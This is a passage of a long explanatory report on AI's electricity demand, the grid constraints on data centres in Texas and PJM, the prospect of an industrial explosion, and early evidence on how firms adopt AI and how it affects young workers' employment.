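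The IEA says that inference now uses more energy than training, but ordinary chat accounts for very little of AI's electricity use. The agency calculates that ten billion queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, would use less than 4 TWh a year even at a generous one watt-hour each. That is under 1% of what data centres consume. The rest of AI's electricity must go to training, video, business use and agents that work through many steps. The companies that publish figures per query don't say how they will divide their computing power among these uses, so outsiders can't check the split between training and inference very well.

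AI research needs both training and inference. Experiments mostly consist of training models, while an automated researcher uses inference to read papers and write code. If a laboratory ran a million automated researchers, its use of inference could rise enormously even if it gained no customers.

### How forecasters project demand

The simplest projection divides the growth in computation by the growth in the efficiency of the hardware:

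growth in electricity use = growth in computation ÷ growth in computation per watt-hour

The IEA finds that leading AI chips have delivered roughly 30% to 40% more computation per watt each year over the past decade. If efficiency rises by 35% a year, modest differences in how fast AI companies increase their computation lead to very large differences in electricity use. If computation grows 2.5-fold each year, electricity use grows 1.85-fold a year, or nearly twelvefold over four years. If computation only doubles each year, electricity use grows 1.48-fold a year, or not quite fivefold over four years.

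Software efficiency doesn't appear in this formula. A better algorithm gets more out of each unit of computation, but the formula requires an assumption about whether companies then use less computation or do more with the same amount.

The IEA avoids part of this problem by counting servers. It takes the industry's projections of how many AI chips factories will ship and works out how much electricity those chips will use. In its central case, yearly shipments grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, when companies add about 20 GW of AI servers a year. This method is sensible for the next few years, because chip production limits how many servers companies can run. It is less useful after that, since factories can expand if demand is high enough. The IEA says that electricity use after 2030 could be higher than it expects.

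### What it would take to double every year

Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre at about 0.95 GW in September 2026. It found that the power needs of leading AI clusters doubled roughly every year between 2019 and 2025. If the largest site's power needs kept doubling each year, they would reach about 1.9 GW in September 2027, 3.8 GW in 2028, 7.6 GW in 2029 and 15 GW in 2030.

For this to happen, at least three things would have to be true:

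- **Somebody pays for it.** The IEA says an advanced AI data centre can cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the chips. At that price, 15 GW would cost about $600 billion to $760 billion. The leading data-centre companies together planned to spend $715 billion on everything in 2026.
- **One site gets a large part of the world's AI chips.** It would have to add 7.6 GW in the last year alone. If cooling and other equipment take a sixth of that, the servers account for 6.3 GW, nearly a third of the 20 GW that the IEA expects the whole world to add that year.
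- **One place can supply the power.** Peak demand for electricity in the whole of Texas has never exceeded 85 GW. A single customer would need more than a sixth of that.

A single 15 GW site by 2030 therefore looks unlikely. It seems much more plausible that one company will have 15 GW across all its sites, especially if companies learn to train a model at several sites at once. The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centres whose combined capacity rose from less than 2 GW to about 17 GW in two years. They should reach about 50 GW when complete, an average of slightly more than half a gigawatt each.

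The largest site would have to more than triple in power every year from now to reach the 100 GW that Aschenbrenner projected for a single cluster in 2030. He relied on a faster trend than the one Epoch AI measured, and the IEA's data on chip production provide no evidence that such a cluster could be built by then.

### Why published projections differ

Two other projections, both for the United States, appear often in the debate. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published one in December 2024. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, published the other in August 2025. Their numbers differ greatly from the IEA's, mainly because they measure different things.

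| Source | What it counts | Starting point | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEA | Energy, all data centres, worldwide | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 to 1,000 TWh in 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Energy, all data centres, United States | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | Power capacity, AI only, United States | About 5 GW in 2025 | More than 50 GW in 2030 |

Epoch AI and EPRI's 50 GW of capacity would use 438 TWh a year running constantly at full power, or 219 TWh at half power on average. The higher figure is almost as much as the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use worldwide, while the lower one fits the IEA's projection fairly comfortably. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from how heavily people expect the machines to be used.

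Forecasts still disagree. The IEA's 2025 report projected that US data centres would use about 426 TWh in 2030. If their use grows steadily towards that figure, it will reach about 320 TWh in 2028, which is at the bottom of Lawrence Berkeley's range. Both build their estimates from the servers that companies install, but Lawrence Berkeley allows for a wide range of chip shipments, while the IEA's central case assumes that shortages limit them. Epoch AI and EPRI mostly extrapolate from past growth in training computation. They expect the largest training run in 2030 to need between 4 and 16 GW, so the 15 GW in the example above is near the top of their range.

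Schmidt's figure of 96 extra gigawatts by 2030 is close to the capacity increase in Lawrence Berkeley's high case. All the projections in the table are based on AI continuing to improve and spread more or less as it has so far, so they don't show how much electricity an intelligence explosion would need.

### The forecasts that failed around 2000

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in Forbes that computers already used about 13% of US electricity, and that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley found that Mills had overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. Office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity in 2000, or 3% with telephone networks and the manufacture of the equipment, and the share never came near half.

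The forecasters' biggest mistake was to greatly overestimate how much power ordinary computers and network equipment already used. They then projected rapid growth from that inflated figure. This mistake is less likely today because company reports and counts of chip shipments give a better starting point, although the IEA still calls the data patchy.

A later episode gives a stronger reason for doubt. Eric Masanet and colleagues found in 2020 that the amount of computing in the world's data centres had grown more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use had risen only about 6%. A projection based on the growth in computing alone would have overestimated electricity use by a factor of six.

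But companies could make many of the savings from that period only once. They moved work from half-idle servers in office basements to large data centres that kept their machines busy and cooled them well. The IEA reports that the best large sites now use only 10% to 20% more electricity than their computing equipment does, so even perfect cooling would save them less than a fifth. AI chips are still improving by 30% to 40% a year, but the amount of computation that companies want is growing faster.

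Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US data centres' electricity use tripled from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023, and most of the AI boom came later. The lesson of 2000 is still a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a curve or add up every announced project, but it doesn't justify expecting flat demand.

### Whether an explosion needs more power

An intelligence explosion in software could push electricity use either way, because better software cuts the power each task needs but also encourages people to run more tasks. Economists call this second effect the rebound. When it is large enough to cancel the whole saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Which effect wins depends on how strongly people respond to a lower cost. Economists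 measure this with the price elasticity of demand. If software becomes ten times as efficient and the cost of a task falls tenfold, the result is:

| Elasticity of demand | Number of tasks | Electricity used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

In 2025, demand for AI seems to have grown faster than its energy efficiency. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Google reported a 33-fold drop for its own text prompts in the year to May 2025. Yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres still rose 50% over 2025. If the tenfold figure applied to all their work, they did about 15 times as much work. The major model providers reported only about three times as many active users, so each user would account for about five times as much work.

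That calculation is rough, because the tenfold figure comes from comparing similar tasks and much of the electricity went to training. But some uses of AI take far more electricity than others. In tests that the IEA cites, one medium-sized model's chips used 0.05 watt-hours to write a plain answer and 7.6 watt-hours with reasoning switched on. The IEA estimates that a task in which the model reasons and acts over several steps takes about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much as the plain answer. If efficiency improved tenfold every year, offsetting a switch from plain answers to such tasks would take three years.

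The pattern is the same over a longer period. Anson Ho and colleagues found, in research cited by the IEA, that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, software becomes roughly 180 times as efficient in five years. Yet the world's stock of AI servers has grown 18-fold since 2020.

This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, because investors might have bought many of these chips anyway as models became more capable and rivals bought too. In January 2025, shares in US power producers fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had apparently trained cheaply. Many investors thought the world would need fewer chips as a result. But the largest technology companies went on to spend more than $400 billion that year and planned to spend 75% more in 2026, so a large, visible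 gain in efficiency at least didn't stop them from building.

The price of electricity is also unlikely to hold AI companies back. Suppose power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a data centre's equipment lasts five years. Running one kilowatt of data centre capacity constantly over those five years costs about $3,500, while building it costs $40,000 or more. Electricity is then about 7% or 8% of the total, so doubling its price would make AI less than a tenth more expensive.

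An explosion would probably strengthen the rebound. The number of people and their available time limit chatbot use, but automated researchers can work without anyone waiting for an answer. If AI made research labour almost free, chips for experiments would become the main constraint on research, and laboratories would pay a great deal for more of them. If returns to research fell quickly, extra chips would add little progress, so the rebound would weaken, but the explosion would not last either.

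An intelligence explosion doesn't need more power to begin, but it would very likely make companies want more. How much they could use in the first few years depends on the supply of chips. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the world can make enough advanced memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, or about 30 GW with cooling. Running all of it constantly would add about 260 TWh of demand each year. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA already expects world consumption to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year. Even a software explosion in 2027 therefore could not overwhelm the world's electricity supply that year, although it could make the strain on supply much worse in the places where the chips are installed.

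The result changes if AI also speeds up chip production. Suppose factories make 25 GW of AI servers in 2027 and double their output every year, to 200 GW in 2030. If all these servers ran constantly, they and their cooling would use about 3,900 TWh a year by the end of 2030, nearly 12% of the electricity the IEA expects the world to consume that year. At today's prices, the data centres for 2030 alone would cost at least $8 trillion. This growth is far beyond anything the IEA projects, and AI would have to shorten the two years a new chip factory now takes to start production. AI could also design chips that need much less power, which would lower the total unless companies made more of them.

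Faster economic growth would also raise energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. This may exceed the energy used by data centres themselves, because their 3% of electricity in 2030 would be less than 1% of total energy use. But the estimate assumes that AI improves productivity one task at a time, mostly in offices. If AI brings a century of technological progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, new factories and machines could need far more energy than the data centres used to design them.

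## Whether power can be built fast enough, and what happens if it cannot

Even if the number of AI chips grew very fast, they would at first use only a small share of the world's electricity. But each data centre has to connect to a particular grid, and that grid needs enough power stations and lines to serve everyone on its busiest day.

A grid can run short of capacity at peak times even when it can produce plenty of energy over the year. Suppose a region's power stations can reliably produce 100 gigawatts. Demand averages 60 gigawatts and reaches 98 on the hottest afternoon of the year. If companies connect data centres that constantly draw five gigawatts, the region can supply them easily in almost every hour, but it is three gigawatts short on that afternoon. Over the year, its power stations could still produce about 50% more energy than everyone uses.

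Neighbouring grids can also differ in whether they have enough capacity. T&D World's *MISO Reports Sufficient Capacity for Winter 2026-2027* says that MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, secured offers of 134.7 gigawatts for the winter, against an expected peak demand of 113.4 gigawatts. PJM, a neighbouring grid operator, has failed to buy enough capacity in two consecutive auctions.

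### From a request to a running site

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load. If they can't, somebody has to order transformers, which change the voltage, and perhaps build new lines. If the region has no spare generating capacity, it also needs new power stations, which go through a similar process.

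Grid connection studies have become faster. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sold across state lines, told six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), PJM, one of the six, responded with a plan to study new customers and new power stations together in a 12-month cycle. In The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026), a FERC official estimates that connecting a new power station now takes 375 days at best and roughly two years or more at worst, and he considers even the worst case an improvement.

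New power equipment can take years to get. The IEA said in 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for a large transformer, and that a new transmission line took four to eight years in advanced economies. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of turbines ordered or reserved, and to make about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years.

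| Step | Approximate wait |
| --- | --- |
| Study of a new data centre's connection | 1 year, under PJM's proposal |
| Study and connection of a new power station | 1 to 2 years, sometimes more |
| Large transformer | Up to 4 years |
| Gas turbine | About 4 years |
| Transmission line | 4 to 8 years |

The equipment figures are about a year old or more, so current waits may differ. Many of the steps can overlap, so the total wait is closer to the longest step than to the sum of them all. The IEA says a data centre takes two to three years to build. A developer who needs only a transformer might therefore finish the building a year before the power arrives, while one who needs a new line could wait another five years.

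### Texas and its 474 gigawatts of requests

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect to the Texas grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, responded by delaying Batch Zero, its first attempt to study large customers as a group (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The queue held more than 1,800 requests, about 90% of them for data centres. The requests totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand of a little over 90 gigawatts.

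Companies will not build most of these projects. A company that wants one 500-megawatt site might apply in five places and build wherever it gets approval first. The queue then shows 2,500 megawatts, 2,000 of which will never be built. Texas legislators seem to have been concerned about such requests. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) notes that a state law signed in 2025 makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, prove that they control a site and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need.

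There also aren't enough chips. The IEA expects the world to be adding about 24 gigawatts of AI servers a year by 2030, including their cooling. Even if Texas received all of them, it would take nearly 17 years to fill 400 gigawatts of data centres.

ERCOT's own sorting gives a more realistic list. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* says that in September the operator conditionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and 158 totalling 127.9 gigawatts in a second tier. It excluded another 373, totalling 302.2 gigawatts. The top tier alone equals almost three quarters of Texas's record demand, so the state would have a serious problem even if companies built only the most credible projects.

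Texas had two freezes on data centres and lifted only one in November, though many news reports said the freeze was over. The August order stopped ERCOT from approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed normal permitting on 16 November, and Kern says the first new permit apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed connections. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later.

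Politics may prolong the pause. Scripps News reports in *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* that Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. Opponents in both parties worried about pollution and water as well as the grid. Abbott stopped new connections in a day, although Texas had not run out of power, so public opposition can restrict AI companies well before a physical shortage does.

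Texas has also added a lot of capacity that may not help much when winter demand peaks. Life:Powered's *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem* (2026) calculates that the state's installed capacity grew by 63 gigawatts between 2021 and 2026, nearly all of it solar, wind and batteries, but the output it can count on at the winter peak grew by only 9.3 gigawatts. Expected peak demand grew by 13 gigawatts. Life:Powered is an advocacy group that favours conventional power stations, and its estimate for the coming winter assumes batteries will deliver 26% of their capacity at the peak, while ERCOT assumes 58%. With ERCOT's figure, the safety margin is about the same as last winter's.

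### What PJM's customers pay

PJM's grid serves 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. It pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, separately from paying for the electricity they produce, and sets the price by auction. Hammer, in *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*, gives the prices, along with estimates by PJM's independent market monitor of how much data centres added to the cost:

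| Year beginning June | Price per megawatt-day | Shortfall against PJM's standard | Cost added by data centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $28.92 | None | No estimate |
| 2025 | $269.92 | None | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 (the maximum allowed) | None | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 (the maximum) | About 6,500 megawatts | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 (the maximum) | 6,831 megawatts | $6.3 billion |

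The price applies to nearly all the capacity PJM buys, so a fairly small amount of new demand can cost everybody a lot. PJM bought 138,318 megawatts in the latest auction, so each extra $10 per megawatt-day adds about $500 million a year.

PJM (2026) explains that its standard allows one shortage event in ten years, and that missing it means thinner reserves and more risk. The shortfall does not mean that PJM expects blackouts every summer. The generating capacity it has secured still exceeds expected peak demand by 14.7%.

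Higher prices have brought little new supply. The July 2026 auction secured only 525 megawatts of new and upgraded generation, about a thirteenth of the shortfall. One reason is probably that PJM held the auction less than two years before the power had to be available, and developers need longer than that to get a gas turbine. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) adds that a price cap can discourage investment. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) concludes that prices fixed for a single year are not enough to attract new power stations, which suggests that removing the cap alone would not solve the problem.

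Customers pay the cost whether or not they have anything to do with AI. In Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), the market monitor attributes 38% of the latest auction's $16.4 billion to data centres. That comes to about $94 a year for each person PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it and some utilities avoid the auction price because they own power stations. Prices are also high for other reasons. Hammer mentions that PJM lost more than nine gigawatts of older power stations between 2023 and 2025, and that new rules credit wind and solar with less capacity.

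Much of this money pays for capacity to serve data centres that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reports that forecasts of new data centres accounted for $21.3 billion of the $47.2 billion total in the three auctions before July. If companies build fewer than PJM expects, its customers will have paid billions because PJM overestimated the shortage. Consumer advocates in five states therefore asked FERC in late November to postpone the next auction, which PJM planned to begin on 9 December. Phillips, in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*, reports that PJM's board refused, arguing that PJM was already short of capacity and that the cap would keep costs from rising.

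The monitor wants data centres either to contract for their own power stations or to buy capacity in an auction that excludes other customers. This is sensible, because companies would then bear the cost of their own wrong forecasts. PJM has instead planned a single emergency purchase to cover the shortfall. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* says that in September FERC suspended the plan for five months because its division of costs might be unfair. PJM has since proposed dividing the costs according to the growth in large loads. The new supply would not have to be running until June 2032.

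### When a data centre leaves the grid

NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, has two concerns about data centres. The first is that demand will outgrow supply. NERC forecasts that US summer peak demand will rise by 224 gigawatts over ten years. The Energy News Beat's *Grid Margin of Error* (2026) reports that NERC expects 13 of the 23 areas it assesses to have trouble meeting demand within the decade, and rates five as high-risk by 2029.

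So far, grid emergencies have become less frequent. NERC counted 26 alerts of the most serious kind in 2022, 21 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. In its latest winter assessment, NERC found that the outlook had improved even though it expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). Walton (2026) says in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that the main danger is extreme weather in places with too few pipelines or power lines. Such weather would be dangerous even without AI, but growing demand leaves less spare capacity to handle it.

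NERC's other concern is that data centres can stop using power too quickly. When lightning or a fallen branch causes a fault on a line, the voltage drops for a moment. Protective equipment at a data centre may respond by switching the whole site to batteries and diesel generators. If many sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand, and its voltage and frequency rise. Operators then have to cut generation before the disturbance damages equipment or makes power stations shut down automatically.

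In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid within seconds. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) mentions several incidents in 2024 and 2025 in which more than a gigawatt reportedly disconnected at once, and warns that a large load can also cause trouble when it reconnects. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, compares the speed of these disconnections to that of a large generator failing.

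NERC (2026) found that planning studies had not predicted these events. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* explains that planners' tools do not properly model how such sites behave during a disturbance. NERC also found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with them. A grid with plenty of spare power stations would have the same problem, but requiring data centres to stay connected through brief drops in voltage can largely fix it.

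The response has been slow compared with the growth of the sites. According to Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*, NERC formed a task force three months after the July 2024 incident, published its review a year after the incident and issued a first alert in September 2025. It issued its most serious alert by May 2026, about 22 months after the incident. Epoch AI found that the power needs of the largest AI clusters doubled every year until 2025. If that pace continued, they grew about 3.6-fold over those 22 months. The trade journalist Sonal Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM took separate proposals on computational loads to FERC in November.

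### Ways around the wait

Data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to use less power in the few hours when the grid is most stretched. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University tested this idea in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took several years of hourly demand for 22 US grid regions, which cover about 95% of the country's peak demand, and calculated how much constant new demand each could serve without exceeding its existing peak, provided the new customers cut back whenever necessary:

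| Share of the new customers' yearly energy they give up | Hours a year with some reduction, on average | New demand the grids could serve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 85 | 76 gigawatts |
| 0.5% | 177 | 98 gigawatts |
| 1% | 366 | 126 gigawatts |

The smallest of these figures is well above the 50 gigawatts of AI capacity that Epoch AI and EPRI expect the United States to have in 2030. Most of the reductions are partial, so a site that gives up 0.5% of its energy loses the equivalent of 44 hours at full power each year. A company that connects a year earlier in return gains more than 8,700 hours of use. Even though an idle gigawatt of AI chips wastes about $1 million an hour, the company gains far more from connecting early than it loses from the reductions.

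The figures are an upper limit because Norris and colleagues did not account for how much electricity the power lines within each region can carry. A grid might have 18 gigawatts of spare capacity in total but none at the substation where a company wants to build. Power stations also need maintenance, which operators schedule in the same low-demand hours that new data centres would fill.

Grid operators are starting to write rules for data centres that can cut their power use on request. PJM has proposed letting data centres connect sooner if they can reduce their use within five minutes of an instruction. Holland & Knight say that a site that fails to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, and one that fails twice would lose it permanently. Operators choose the timing and size of these reductions, so they help the grid, unlike the sudden disconnections that worry NERC.

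Companies can also give a data center its own power plant. Kern finds that the Texas projects actually being built have a customer and their own source of power. His examples are the campus in Abilene, where Oracle has delivered six of eight buildings with an estimated 618 megawatts, and a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but companies then have to wait for turbines, and the exhaust from gas generators is one of the things that angered Texans. PJM also wants to let customers subtract at most 50 megawatts of on-site generation from their demand, so a 300-megawatt site with 300 megawatts of its own turbines would still count as a 250-megawatt customer.

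Solar panels and batteries don't need turbines. A panel in a sunny place produces about a quarter of its maximum output on average, so a site that constantly draws one gigawatt needs at least four gigawatts of panels and enough batteries to last the night. Long spells of bad weather are harder to cover. Life:Powered reports that during a storm in January 2026, batteries in Texas delivered on average only about 6% of their capacity overnight, because a few hours of charge had to last. Most designs therefore keep some gas generators in reserve. Kyle Baranko and colleagues estimated in 2024 that an off-grid site in the US Southwest could get 90% of its electricity from solar for $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 from gas. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI that the difference would make AI only about 2% more expensive.

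Companies can also build data centers elsewhere. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, far more than anyone has proposed using for AI there. US companies that want to build abroad face mostly legal and political obstacles, such as export controls on chips and the risk of keeping valuable models in another country. Moving within the US, for example from PJM's grid to MISO's, avoids these obstacles, but if many companies do it, they will soon use up the spare capacity that attracted them.

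### Whether AI could speed up construction

All these waits assume that people build power stations and factories roughly as they do now. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought question this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect a feedback loop in physical production, in three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** Everyone on a building site or in a factory gets expert instructions at every step. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
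2. **Robots replace the workers.** Robot factories build more robot factories, and the whole stock could double about once a year with present physical technology.
3. **Very small machines build things.** Davidson and Hadshar think such machines could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

Their argument is stronger for some delays than for others. Most of a four-year wait for a gas turbine is spent behind other customers, since making one takes far less time. If manufacturers doubled their output, they would clear the same backlog in two years. AI could help by designing production lines and training new staff quickly. It can also speed up grid-connection studies, and PJM is already working with Google on this. But if a project needs a one-year study and then four years to build a transmission line, finishing the study in a day still leaves a four-year wait.

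The robots would also start from a small number. If 10,000 robots could do construction work as well as people, and their number doubled every year, there would be 10 million after ten years, roughly the number of construction workers in the United States. For most of that decade, people would still do most of the building. The first stage therefore matters most for the next few years, and it depends on whether workers who follow an AI's instructions could produce ten times as much. Nobody has shown anything close to this on a construction site, where workers often wait for materials, inspections and each other.

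Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, argues that people who imagine a data centre as a country of 50 million geniuses forget that a country also consumes energy and materials. He expects limits such as permits, grid capacity and copper supplies. Hagens says he is not an AI expert, and his essay doesn't estimate how much any of these would slow AI down. But some of them would be hard for even a very capable AI to remove. For example, a landowner can take a power company to court over a new line, and better AI might not shorten the case, because both sides could use it to write longer arguments.

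### Energy as a brake

A shortage of power slows the hardware loop much more than the software loop. If factories made 200 gigawatts of AI servers in 2030, as in the earlier example, the servers would need about 240 gigawatts of power including cooling, which is more than NERC expects US peak demand to grow in ten years. Unless construction sped up enormously, most of the chips would have no power, and companies would stop ordering them. Data centres without a grid connection couldn't overload the grid. A hardware explosion would therefore need something like Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion alongside it. Otherwise it would slow down until builders caught up, giving regulators and everyone else more time.

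The software loop could continue on existing sites. Suppose that training computation and software efficiency have each been tripling every year, and that companies then can't get any more power for three years. Software efficiency still rises 27-fold if it keeps its pace. If new chips do 35% more computation per watt each year, replacing old chips also gives companies about 2.5 times as much computation from the same power by the end of the three years. Together these raise effective compute 66-fold, which previously took a little under two years. In this example, three years without new power would therefore reduce progress by only about a third.

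The real loss could be larger if labour can't easily replace the extra chips that laboratories would have used for experiments. It could be smaller if automated researchers found improvements faster than people do. A shortage might also push companies to put more effort into software, the easiest way left to get ahead. The grid would then avoid a surge in demand, but the public would gain no extra time to prepare.

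The grid is therefore most at risk if AI progress depends on building more data centers and officials connect them before there is enough power. PJM comes closest to this today, and the result so far has been higher bills and smaller reserves. Ordinary growth in AI use can explain these effects, since PJM's prices first jumped in a July 2024 auction, when AI could do very little research on its own.

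Evidence on what currently limits AI companies is mixed. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company risked having chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Yet the large AI data centres that the IEA tracks have kept growing quickly, so shortages of power and chips have made growth slower or more expensive without stopping it. METR's finding of no bottleneck at Anthropic covers only 12 months, and almost every step in supplying power to a new site takes longer than that. Most of the computing power Anthropic will use in 2027 will come from sites that already have a power connection or will soon get one, so a power shortage would mainly affect sites that companies want to open in 2028 or later.

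## How fast firms and jobs are changing

The claim that society could not keep up with AI applies to labour markets as well as power grids. If AI were already overwhelming labour markets, surveys of firms and payroll records would probably show it. The clearest warning sign so far is among workers in their early twenties, and economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

### How many firms use AI

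The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about AI. At first it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, which left out a shop that used a chatbot to write its advertisements. In November 2025, it began asking about AI in any business function. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give the results:

| Month | Question | Share of firms using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
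| September 2023 | Goods or services | 3.7% |
| October 2025 | Goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17% |
| October 2026 | Any business function | 24% |

Most of the jump in late 2025 probably comes from the question's new wording, so joining the two series would exaggerate the growth. Use grew by about 60% a year under the old question and by about 45% a year under the new one. Both rates are fast, but neither suggests that adoption is speeding up.

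Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share reaches 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. According to figures from the National Academies, 57% of firms that use AI use it in only one to three business functions, and 66% use it only to help people with tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones.

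The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who saw any effect on their company's operating earnings also stayed flat, at 37%.

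This suggests that buying agents does not quickly raise profits, though the question about earnings is crude, because a company whose gain grew from 1% to 5% of earnings would give the same answer in both years. Most adoption is also still to come. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* says that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, the leading function, and only 3% in manufacturing.

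### Much more code, slightly more software

Software development shows how a large gain at one stage of work can shrink before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone produced:

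| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a product for launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, close to the 0.2 that Jones uses for tasks in the whole economy.

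If writing code and the later stages of the work are equally important, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if AI also doubled what people could do in the later stages, output would rise to about 2.3 times the original. A bottleneck can therefore hold back most of AI's effect on output for years, and much of that effect can then arrive quickly once the bottleneck eases.

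Demirer and colleagues calculated the estimate from the same gap between code and releases, so it is not independent proof of a bottleneck. The gap might instead exist because each release contains more than before, or because AI writes longer code to do the same thing. The study also misses much of the software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be helping more.

The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. AI can write an app in an afternoon, but that doesn't give people more time to try new apps. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

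### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compared how employment had changed in each age group since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

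Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

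The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose those jobs. Reduced hiring alone can shrink an occupation only as fast as its workers leave. If a tenth leave each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation takes between six and seven years to halve, while layoffs could halve it in a month.

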